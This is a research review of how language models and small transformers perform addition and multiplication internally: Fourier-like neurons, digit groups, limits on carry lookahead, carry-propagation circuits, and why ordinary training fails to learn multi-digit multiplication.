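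The 28 neurons don't seem to carry all the information the model needs about the size of a sum. For four hours after 18:00, the neurons with periods of 50 and 100 barely activate. The circles for 2, 5, 10 and 20 can't distinguish 22 from 2, so the model must get the difference between 22:00 and 02:00 from elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with large periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

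### Heuristics or parts of an adder?

Suppose a neuron fires for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic, Feucht and colleagues would put it in the period-10 group of an adder, and both descriptions could be correct.

The labels used for Llama 3 8B hide some of the regularity. Nikankin and colleagues classified remainders after division by 2 and 5 as "modulo", but remainders after division by 10 and 100 as "digit pattern". They found no matches for divisors of 16 and above, but that doesn't rule out neurons with a period of 20. Neighbouring numbers are 18 degrees apart on a circle that repeats every 20 numbers, so a neuron that responds most to one remainder responds almost as strongly to the next, and a little noise would stop it from matching either.

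Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) offer a third description in *Modular Arithmetic*, where "modular" means built from separate modules. Using only sums without carries, they identified groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the units, tens or hundreds. They then replaced a group's activity during one sum with its activity during another. When the units group's activity came from 261 + 512 = 773, the model changed its answer to 347 + 231 from 578 to 573. These replacements produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

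Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are partly fragments of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. But the groups are broad and include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied.

With noisy data, a circle for the tens digit would also look much like a circle with period 100. The tens-digit circle puts all the numbers from 70 to 79 at one point, while the period-100 circle spreads them over about 32 degrees. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each digit position in Llama 3 8B.

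The two explanations predict different errors. Baeumel and colleagues took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. If the model handles each digit separately, it should answer 572. If it picks the number ending in 2 that is closest to its estimate, it should answer 582, which is 4 away from 578, while 572 is 6 away. Over 200 such cases, answers like 572 gained the most probability. This is only weak evidence that the model handles digits separately, because in many cases the number without the carry is also the closer one. Sorting the cases by which number is closer would be a better test.

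A list of labeled neurons describes an algorithm if one scheme predicts what each neuron does and what goes wrong without that neuron. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly treats an algorithm as a general strategy that different circuits can carry out. It argues that small networks trained on modular addition all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, whether their circuits follow the Clock or the Pizza method.

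Llama's adder meets much of this standard. It adds the two numbers separately on each circle, which explains why the neurons read and write the same period, why the model sometimes answers 114 for 14, and why silencing the parity neurons favours the neighbouring months. The labels in a bag of heuristics could explain the parity result, but not the other two.

The scheme does less well at predicting ordinary mistakes. Nobody has used it to predict which 5% of sums Llama will get wrong, and most of the errors on months come from the conversion after the addition. Its coverage also seems uneven. Two odd numbers make an even sum, but as Feucht and colleagues describe the parity neurons, neither specialises in that case. One would expect a heuristic to be incomplete in this way.

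The other heuristics may belong to a different stage. Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons per operator in the second half of the network, while the 28 are all in layer 18. Later neurons could use the circles to support particular answers, such as the numbers from 250 to 259. But the neurons for multiples of 13 that Nikankin and colleagues found in multiplication don't obviously fit with circles based on 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, with numbers up to 100, in one model, and they caution that these neurons may not have counterparts elsewhere.

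Nobody has yet matched the two sets of neurons, which come from different versions of Llama. One could check for a match directly by running the heuristic-labelling procedure on the 28 neurons and seeing whether each neuron's label predicts its period.

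## Long carries: pretrained models and small models trained only to add

Unlike Llama 3, many models write the answer to a short sum one digit at a time from left to right. This makes the first digit the hard one, because it can depend on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 147 + 252 is 399, but 147 + 256 is 403.

Most sums don't need this. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry, and there are 100 possible pairs of tens digits. Of these, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. The units only matter for the ten pairs that add up to 9, such as 4 and 5. In those cases a carry arrives from the units 45% of the time. If a model ignored the units and always guessed "no carry" when the tens add up to 9, it would get the hundreds digit wrong in

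10% × 45% = 4.5%

of sums. In longer numbers, a model that looked two columns ahead would get a given digit wrong only 10% × 10% × 45% = 0.45% of the time. Each further column cuts the error by a factor of ten, so training on ordinary sums gives a model less and less reason to look further ahead.

### One digit of lookahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argued that language models look only one column ahead when adding. They tested Llama 3 8B and three models that write one digit at a time (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) on addition problems with numbers from 100 to 899.

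The researchers first trained linear probes to read all three digits of the answer just before the model writes the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They read the units digit correctly less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers proposed that these models use the tens column to determine whether to carry, and carry at random when the tens digits add up to 9.

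From this rule they predicted that the first digit would be right 97.4% of the time. This treats the 19 possible totals of two digits, 0 to 18, as equally likely, with the rule failing half the time on one of them, 9. But ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits, choosing at random whether to carry fails in 5% of sums. Always guessing "no carry" fails in 4.5%, so a model that ignores the units can get at most about 95.5% of first digits right.

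| Model | Correct first digits, no worked example | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The first two models are near this limit, but Gemma 2 9B is clearly above it, so it must use some information about the units.

Baeumel and colleagues also built sets of 100 sums for each kind of carry. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right on three of them:

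| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The errors are concentrated where the researchers expected them. But a model that ignored the units would treat the second and third kinds of sum alike. If Mistral predicted a carry in 77% of the second kind, it would also predict one in about 77% of the third, and get only 23% of those right. Each model's accuracies on the two kinds should then add up to about 100%, but they add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B.

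All three models therefore make some use of the units, although the probes detected little of this, possibly because they tested for the exact units digit of the answer. The model only needs to represent whether the units add up to at least ten, and a probe trained to detect that might do much better.

The researchers suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry when it is unsure. This could explain why it does better on the second kind of sum than on the third, but not why it does well on both. Its results also fit its overall score. With random digits, error rates of 6% and 20% on these two kinds of sum would produce

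10% × (45% × 6% + 55% × 20%) ≈ 1.4%

wrong first digits, which is close to the 1.2% in the first table. For Mistral the same calculation gives 2.6%, but it got 6% wrong, so it must also make mistakes of other kinds.

A wrong first digit affects the digits that follow. On 246 + 155 = 401, a model that begins with 3 tends to continue with 391, not 301. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps the answer as close as possible to the true sum. However, 391 is also what column addition gives if you forget the carry from the units. Their other example is harder to explain as a carry error. On 256 + 142 = 398, a model that begins with 4 tends to write 400. A false carry would give 408 or 498, so 400 looks more like rounding.

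### Adding more than two numbers

The accuracy of all four models fell steeply as they added more numbers at a time, up to eleven. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the same limited lookahead. With four numbers, a column can pass on a carry of up to 3, so the carry out of the next column is uncertain whenever that column's own total ends in 7, 8 or 9. They predicted that first-digit accuracy would fall from 97.4% for two numbers to 87.8% for four and 54% for eleven. Mistral and the Gemma models followed this prediction closely, but did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more numbers.

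Most of the predicted fall comes from assuming that the model guesses at random. It could instead choose the more likely carry. When four random digits are added, the carry is 1 or 2 about 91% of the time. If the next column's total ends in 9, any carry is enough to push it over, and one arrives 93% of the time. If the total ends in 7, only a carry of 3 is enough, which happens 2% of the time. Only a total ending in 8 is hard to call, because the carry it needs arrives 40% of the time. Choosing the more likely option would fail in

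10% × (7% + 40% + 2%) ≈ 4.9%

of sums, hardly more than with two numbers.

| Numbers added | Baeumel and colleagues' prediction | Random digits, random guess | Random digits, more likely carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 95.1% |

A short lookahead therefore doesn't explain the fall by itself. The models would also have to guess badly or have trouble with something else, such as adding four or more digits in one column. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models see few sums with eight or more numbers in training, and sums with four or five could also be rare, though less so.

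### Carries within a token and between tokens

Llama 3 8B got at least 99% of the hundreds digits right on every kind of two-number sum, including those where a carry starts in the units and reaches the hundreds. The probes also recovered all three digits of its answer. A single forward pass can therefore handle such a carry, whether the model moves it from column to column or combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do.

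The difference probably comes from what each model has to produce. Llama 3 has to output the units digit together with the hundreds digit, so every sum in its training rewarded it for working out the units. When Gemma writes the hundreds digit, the units affect that digit in only about one sum in ten.

If this is right, Llama should have the same trouble at the boundary between two tokens. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with six-digit numbers, which Llama reads and writes in two groups of three digits. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the tens digits produce a carry. It raises the sum of the hundreds digits from 9 to 10, and the resulting carry changes the last digit of the answer's first token. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such cases.

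Llama 3 70B got this digit right in 48% of these sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves. But it got only 79% right when there were no carries. Limited lookahead can't explain those errors, so the larger model also had some other difficulty with these prompts.

### Long sums in leading models

The leading models that Bie and colleagues tested on sums of up to 100 digits made many errors at close carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. A short lookahead would produce errors at both totals. If a column's own digits add up to 9, the total is 9 without a carry from the right and 10 with one, and a model that uses too few columns to determine the carry may get either total wrong.

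But in about half of close carries, the column reaches 9 because its digits add up to 8 and a carry arrives, or reaches 10 because its digits add up to 10 and no carry arrives. A model that looks one column ahead should get these right. Bie and colleagues count all close carries together, so their figures don't show whether the errors come mainly from columns whose own digits add up to 9. Counting the two types separately would be a good test of the lookahead explanation.

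They did test whether errors at different close carries are independent. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what we would expect from a fixed risk of error at each close carry, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number. This makes sense if distance matters, because a carry could come from only the few columns that remain.

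In the other common error, which Bie and colleagues call misalignment, a model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. This error has little to do with carrying. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the second number two places to the right produces an answer that begins 556789. Misalignment and close carries together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were at close carries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers.

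GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold three digits each, but a number of any other length ends in a shorter token. In very long sums, matching digits by place value can therefore be harder than carrying. A small network that receives each digit as a separate token in a fixed position largely avoids this problem.

### Does a model handle each digit separately?

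The study that found a separate circle for each digit position in Llama 3 8B also examined the model's errors when adding several numbers. The wrong answers tended to share most of their digits with the correct answer but could be far from it in value. An example would be answering 278 instead of 578.

The same study asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If the model were comparing overall sizes, 143 and 943 should be much easier to tell apart than 143 and 149, but it did slightly worse on the hundreds than on the units.

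The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues describe in *Modular Arithmetic* suggest the same thing. To find the units group, they looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes one pair of units digits from another. Such a neuron would respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both add a 7 and a 1 in the units. They found groups for each digit position in Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B as well as in Llama 3 8B. Replacing one group's activity during addition produced exactly the intended answer in 44 to 54% of cases for OLMo, but only 15 to 33.5% for Llama 3 70B.

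They also tested whether the tens group passes a carry to the hundreds. They took the group's activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 8B should then answer 628 if the group also supplies the carry, and 528 if it doesn't. Answers like 528 gained the most probability. Closeness to the original answer can't explain this preference in this example, as it could in the test for units, because 528 and 628 are both 50 away from 578.

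The same kind of replacement had the opposite effect in Gemma 2 9B. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports replacing the activity of Gemma's tens group when the model was about to write the hundreds digit. The probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. Gemma doesn't need to output the tens digit then, so the tens column is useful mainly for the carry. Baeumel and colleagues found no units group in Gemma, which fits the probes' low accuracy on the units digit.

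Llama answers 246 + 155 correctly, so it must also handle carries somehow. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms do this. Their method would probably have missed such mechanisms, because they chose the neurons using only sums without carries.

*Addition in Four Movements* applied linear probes and the logit lens to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and describes a process that does combine the columns into one result. Early layers represent the layout of the problem. Middle layers contain the sum of each column and signals for carries. Deeper layers represent the whole result, and probes can read every digit from them almost perfectly. In the last layers, the correct token becomes the top prediction.

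The two accounts conflict only if the digit groups are supposed to do the whole calculation. Llama could add each column separately in its middle layers and apply the carries afterwards. But the evidence for the carry signals comes from probes, so it doesn't yet show that Llama works this way.

### Small networks that learn to carry

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can add almost perfectly even though they write the leftmost digit first. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez trained the earliest version, a network with a single layer, to add five-digit numbers. It learned to add the digits in each column and to detect columns that produce a carry or add up to 9. It could pass a carry through one column that adds up to 9, but not through several in a row. A second network, with a different random seed and training algorithm, learned essentially the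 same method and had the same weakness.

This weakness is enough to explain how often such a network fails. The chance that a given column produces a carry and the next two columns both add up to 9 is 45% × 10% × 10% = 0.45%. A five-digit sum has three places where this can happen, so the network should fail in about 1.35% of sums, which is close to the 1.26% measured for a single-layer network of this kind.

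Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, later analysed 49 small networks, the best of which reach 99.999% accuracy. Two changes made this accuracy possible. The researchers gave the networks at least one more layer, because adding attention heads to a single layer hadn't helped. They also altered 60% of the training problems to include a larger number of hard cases, mainly by changing digits so that more columns add up to 9. With a single layer, adding hard cases had sped up training but hadn't made the final network more accurate.

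Memorisation can't explain the accuracy, because each network was trained on at most about four million of the roughly ten billion possible addition problems with two five-digit numbers.

The networks sort each column into one of three states:

- **Make:** the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column produces a carry whatever happens to its right.
- **Pass:** the digits add up to 9, so the column produces a carry only if it receives one.
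- **Stop:** the digits add up to 8 or less, so the column never produces a carry.

The network computes whether a carry leaves a block of columns by combining the columns' states, starting with two neighbours. If the left column is "make" or "stop", the pair has that state. If the left column is "pass", the pair takes the state of the right column. The network can then combine the result with the next column in the same way.

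Applied to 147 + 256, the scheme gives:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| State | Stop | Pass | Make |
| Last digit of the column's sum | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The tens are "pass" and the units are "make", so the pair is "make" and the hundreds receive a carry. The network can therefore write the 4 before writing the 0 or the 3. In 147 + 252, the tens and units are both "pass". No carry enters the units from the right, so none reaches the hundreds and the answer is 399.

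The result doesn't depend on how the columns are grouped. With four columns, a network can combine the left pair and the right pair at the same time and then join the results, which is one reason shallow parallel circuits can add long numbers.

In one network that adds five-digit numbers, which the researchers traced in detail, this work begins while the network is still reading the second number. It classifies some columns as soon as it has read both digits. When it reaches the last digit, it combines the tens and the units, and over the next two tokens it brings in the other columns. The first digit of the answer, which is 1 only if the sum has six digits, is ready just before the network has to write it.

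Switching off the attention head that combines the tens and the units damages the first four digits of the six-digit answer but not the last two. The scheme predicts this, because a carry out of the tens can't affect the tens or the units.

The researchers wrote the scheme for this network as an ordinary program and ran it on a million sums without an error. That shows the scheme is correct, but not that the network uses it. To test that, they used patching to swap one carry state for another, and the answer changed as the scheme predicts. They did this detailed work on only four networks and checked the others mainly with automated searches and ablation.

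The two-layer networks trained only on addition got at most three sums in a million wrong for numbers of up to 13 digits. Networks trained only on subtraction were less reliable. One six-digit network failed on two problems in a million, while another with a different random seed failed on 3,889.

Some of the accurate networks learn an exact procedure for carrying but also keep a rough heuristic that the procedure doesn't need. The networks that do both addition and subtraction write the sign of the answer first. After reading only the first digit of the first number, they already lean towards a plus sign if that digit is 8 or 9, which is a reasonable guess but sometimes wrong.

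### A comparison with general-purpose models

In the same paper, Quirke and colleagues contrast these networks with 180 publicly available language models they surveyed in October 2025. Only 7% of those models could add reliably. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) reports more favourable results. The 12 leading models it tested got between 73.8% and 99.8% of sums of two whole numbers right.

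These results are consistent, because one is a share of models and the other a share of sums. A model that gets 99% of sums right has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. The number of models that count as reliable therefore depends heavily on how many sums they have to solve and how long the numbers are. It also depends on whether they are allowed to write out steps or run code, so the 7% shouldn't be read as a limit on what language models can do.

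*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* also found problems that a high score on ordinary sums would hide. Accuracy fell to 7.5% or less when symbols replaced digits, and a model gave different answers to a + b and b + a in up to 20% of cases. Someone who had learned addition as a general rule should cope with both changes. But the symbol test would be just as hard for the small networks, because they were trained only on digits.

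The small networks also have an easier task. They receive one digit per token, so they don't have to recover 1, 4 and 7 from a single token for 147. Each is trained on numbers of one length and has to learn only arithmetic. Most importantly, their training data contained many long carries, which rarely occur in ordinary sums.

Small transformers trained only to add can learn to carry exactly, even with two layers and when they write the first digit first. Gemma and Mistral therefore probably have enough layers to do so. They more plausibly fail to carry exactly because ordinary text provides little training signal for it. If a model already takes the next column to the right into account, exact carrying would correct at most about one first digit in twenty when it adds two numbers, and the model has to learn it from the same text as everything else.

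## Multi-digit multiplication: a method the network can hold but ordinary training misses

Small networks can learn to add exactly, but ordinary training can fail almost completely to teach multiplication to a network that is able to do it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small network in three ways to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The network solved about 1% of the problems after ordinary training, and 99% and 100% after the other two methods.

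### Why the middle digits are hard

Take 5176 × 9739 = 50,409,064. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives 16 small products, and puts each product in a column. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, their product belongs in column i + j. Each column k then has a running total,

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1).

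The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits are the carry.

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 5×9 + 1×3 + 7×7 + 6×9 = 151 | 1×9 + 7×3 + 6×7 = 72 | 7×9 + 6×3 = 81 | 6×9 = 54 |
| Carry from the right | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Running total | 159 | 80 | 86 | 54 |
| Digit of the answer | 9 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Carry to the left | 15 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

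The 9 in the thousands place depends on ten of the 16 products, four from its own column and six from the columns to its right. Even the tens column affects it. If that column had carried 7 instead of 8, the hundreds column would have added up to 79 instead of 80 and also carried 7, making the thousands digit 8. The carries are also much larger than in a sum of two numbers, where a carry is never more than 1.

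The first and last digits are easier. The last digit depends only on 6 × 9. The first digit must be 4 or 5, because a number in the five thousands times one in the nine thousands lies between 45 and 60 million. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that language models learn such shortcuts and can get the first and last digits right in answers that are otherwise wrong.

### Three ways to train one network

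The network has two layers with four attention heads each. It reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, starting with the last, and computes each digit of the answer in one pass. The digits it has already written don't include the carries. Bai and colleagues trained the network from random starting values on 80,800 products, about 0.1% of all products of two four-digit numbers.

In ordinary training, each example contains only the problem and the answer.

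The second method comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). At first, each training example shows the full working, so the example for 12 × 34 includes 48, 360 and the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers remove another eight tokens from the start of the working, so the network has to do more of the calculation internally, until only the problem and the answer are left.

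The third method uses no written working. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and trained it to predict the running total of the column that the network is about to write. The training minimises

(error in the answer) + λ × (average squared error in the running totals),

where λ sets the weight of the second part. For 5176 × 9739, the first four targets are 54, 86, 80 and 159. The readouts don't feed back into the network, so they give it no help when it answers.

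| Training | Layers | Products solved |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 2 | about 1% |
| Problem and answer only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Running totals as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

### What the successful network does

Bai and colleagues mainly examined the network that had learned to multiply while intermediate steps were gradually removed from its training data. Its first layer stores pairs of digits and its second layer retrieves them.

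The hundreds digit of 5176 × 9739 depends on 1 × 9, 7 × 3 and 6 × 7, plus the carry from the tens. When the network processes the 7 in 9739, one attention head in the first layer attends to the pair 7 and 3, while another attends to 6 and 7. Both store their pairs at that position. A head has already stored the pair 1 and 9 at the position of the final 9. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer retrieve these pairs. They also retrieve the pairs 7 and 9 and 6 and 3, which determine most of the carry, from the position where the network wrote the units digit of the answer. The heads attend to the same positions whatever the digits are.

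An attention head can't multiply two digits. If it gives a share α of its attention to the first digit and the rest to the second, its output is roughly

αA + (1 − α)B,

where A and B are vectors for the two digits. For 7 and 3, the network therefore stores a vector that identifies the pair, not the number 21. There are 100 such vectors, and they form ten clusters of ten, one cluster for each value of one of the digits. A later MLP presumably converts each pair into its product, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has a lookup feature for 6 and 9.

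Just before the output, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and each digit sits opposite the one that differs from it by 5, so 3 is opposite 8. These are Fourier features again, mainly with periods 2 and 5. The ordinarily trained network shows no obvious pattern of this kind.

Changing one digit of the problem affects the right digits of the answer in the successful network. In the failing network, the middle digits of the answer hardly change when some of the digits they depend on change. A linear probe also recovers the running total much more accurately from the successful network. Bai and colleagues describe their analysis as partial. It shows where the network keeps the pairs and when it retrieves them, but not how it adds up the products and the carry.

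The network trained on running totals stores and retrieves pairs in a similar way. It also has a head that attends to all the relevant digits at once, so the two successful methods didn't lead to exactly the same solution.

### Where ordinary training stops

The network trained the ordinary way learns the first digit and the last two, then the hundreds digit. It never learns the other four. In 50,409,064, it would reliably get the leading 5 and the final 064, but not the 0409 between them.

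The model still gets 81% of all digits right, or about one and a half digits wrong per answer. Even with no mistakes on the four easy digits, it would have to get the four middle digits right 62% of the time on average to reach that figure. So it seems to have partial rules for the middle digits that are much better than guessing but almost never give a fully correct answer.

Training follows the gradient, which means that each step adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Once the network gets the easy digits right almost every time, nearly all of the gradient comes from the middle digits, yet their error stops falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps even though a much better setting exists. A plateau alone can't prove this, since much longer training might get past it, but the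 network was no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13.

Small changes may fail to help because parts of the method are useless without the others. Three of the four products in the thousands column still reveal little about the digit, because the fourth product and the carry can shift it to almost any value. Similarly, storing pairs in the first layer doesn't improve the answer until the second layer retrieves them.

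In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in small networks that add four numbers. An input digit alone gives no information about most digits of the answer, because the other numbers could make those digits anything. It becomes informative when combined with the carry out of its column. For example, if the hundreds produce no carry, the hundreds digit of the answer can't be smaller than any of the hundreds digits in the problem. The networks first learned the thousands digit, which is the carry from the hundreds, and then the lower digits from left to right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits too. When the networks multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the answer from both ends inwards, much like Bai and colleagues'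 network.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar delay in multiplication by a single digit. The network learns to multiply digits before it learns to use the carries.

The running totals avoid this problem because a closer estimate lowers the loss even when the output digit is still wrong. Suppose the correct total is 159. A network that estimates 150 and one that estimates 80 would both write 0 instead of 9, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. Their squared errors are 81 and 6,241, so the gradient now favours the better estimate.

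Adding up the products can be hard even when the network has written them all down. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small network that writes out its working. For 983 × 43, it correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### A failure of the search

After training, Bai and colleagues' two-layer networks differ only in their weights. They have the same layers and work on the same problems in the same number of passes. The network from ordinary training is therefore not boundedly optimal, because the same machine can run a far better program, which ordinary training failed to find. That network also got only about 1% of its training examples right, so it didn't just memorise them and then fail on new ones.

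This conclusion applies to one small network and one isolated task. Making the same argument about Llama 3 8B would require showing that some setting of its weights does short arithmetic by a better method. A general-purpose model also uses its weights for many other tasks, so a method that works in a network built only for multiplication might impair its performance on those tasks too much.

The comparison is also uneven because both successful methods give the network more to learn from. The running totals can in principle be worked out from the problem, but the network fails to do this. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* likewise describes the written steps as a form of supervision during training. Perhaps ordinary training fails only because its examples provide so little information about the intermediate steps.

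Earlier work shows that a network can do without this help. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network the size of GPT-2 small on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. The examples contained only problems and answers, but the researchers varied how they wrote them:

| Format | Four-digit products solved |
|---|---|
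| Ordinary | 8% |
| Answer reversed | 28% |
| Zeros added to make all numbers equally long | 73% |
| Both changes | 100% |

The added zeros keep each digit in the same position, so short problems become easy cases of the long ones. In a further experiment with numbers of up to 15 digits, the network was almost perfect up to 12 digits.

Bai and colleagues' network already had reversed numbers of equal length, but it had no such supply of easy cases. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how much easy cases matter. A deeper network with reversed answers solved 8.7% of five-digit products. It solved 99.9% when the training data also had a larger share of problems in which all but one digit of the second number is zero. Easy examples can thus lead training to a good solution without showing the network any intermediate results.

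Depth also matters. With reversed answers, Qiu and colleagues' networks solved 33.6% of five-digit products with two layers and 97.4% with four. Both training and depth can therefore limit a network. Extra layers help only if the network learns to use them; Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network did no better than their two-layer one.

### Follow-ups from 2026

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that putting spaces between the digits can be enough for a network to learn multiplication. They trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit products, again with no written steps and no extra target. Without spaces, the network solved 1% of problems and never produced the middle digits reliably. With a space token between neighbouring digits, three networks solved 78%, 80% and 89%, and learned the middle digits last.

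The successful network represents the carry as an angle on a ring, at the space just before the digit it is about to write. To test whether it uses this angle, the researchers paired problems with the same column sum but different carries. If the products in a column add up to 151, for instance, a carry of 10 gives the digit 1 and a carry of 5 gives the digit 6. Copying the activity at that space from the second problem into the first should change the 1 to a 6. Copying after the fifth of the six layers changed the thousands digit as intended in 84% of cases. The experiment can't show whether the space holds the carry or the whole running total, because both change together.

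This result weakens the idea that a network needs to see intermediate steps in training, but it doesn't isolate the search as cleanly as Bai and colleagues' comparison does, because each space also gives the network an extra position to compute in. The researchers suggest that a position with no digit of its own can prepare the next digit, and they propose tests to separate this from other explanations. They also trained the version without spaces only once.

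Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependency appears only when we write the numbers in a line and give the network a fixed number of steps. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. On a two-dimensional grid, a network with 321 parameters learned to multiply binary numbers of up to six digits, and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error.

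Wei's network has a much easier task, though, because the grid already contains every product of two digits and the network only has to add and carry. Its training also showed it the correct next state of the grid at each step, so it too learned from intermediate results. For the longest numbers, it repeated its rule 4,106 times, which a single pass can't do. Wei's result is a good reason not to call multiplication inherently hard, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to find a solution that fits in two layers.

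Bai and colleagues noted in introducing their study that models such as GPT-4 fail at four-digit multiplication, but the best models no longer do. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to multiply four-digit numbers without any working. GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of the problems and Qwen3.5-397B solved 99.3%, though GLM-4.7 solved only 31.5%.

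Errors in smaller language models suggest that they don't all multiply as Satariyan and colleagues' network does. That network's remaining errors are almost always off by one, so the wrong digit also has the wrong parity (odd instead of even, or the reverse). *Close enough?* (2026) describes a language model that solved only 26.5% of three-digit products, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. The parity of the input digits alone can't explain the 91%, since the hundreds digit also depends on the carry from the tens. The model must therefore have some information about that carry, even when it gets the digit wrong.

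## How the heuristics form during training

The small multiplication networks got stuck on partial rules, although their weights could have held a much better method. If language models get stuck similarly, their arithmetic heuristics should appear early in training and stay. If the heuristics are only a stage, another method should come before or after them. To tell which happens, researchers need copies of a model saved at different points in training.

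### Thirteen snapshots of Pythia 6.9B

To study how the heuristics form, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They started from the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, and went back in intervals of 10,000 steps to step 23,000, the earliest at which they found good arithmetic performance.

The researchers first took every neuron with a heuristic label in the final model and checked whether it had the same label in earlier checkpoints. The share that did rose gradually over training.

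A smooth rise in the average doesn't mean that each rule grows gradually, because the average would also rise smoothly if thousands of neurons each switched abruptly at different times. And since a neuron counts for a label only if it passes the 60% threshold, one whose match rose from 58% to 62% would count as new although it had hardly changed.

In the second test, the researchers looked for heuristics that appear in the middle of training and later fall out of use. At each checkpoint, they measured the circuit's faithfulness with all of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons, and again with only those that the final model also has. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. The model therefore drops some heuristics during training, but they contribute less than the ones it keeps. The average includes late checkpoints, which have more neurons in common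 with the final model, so the share may be lower early in training.

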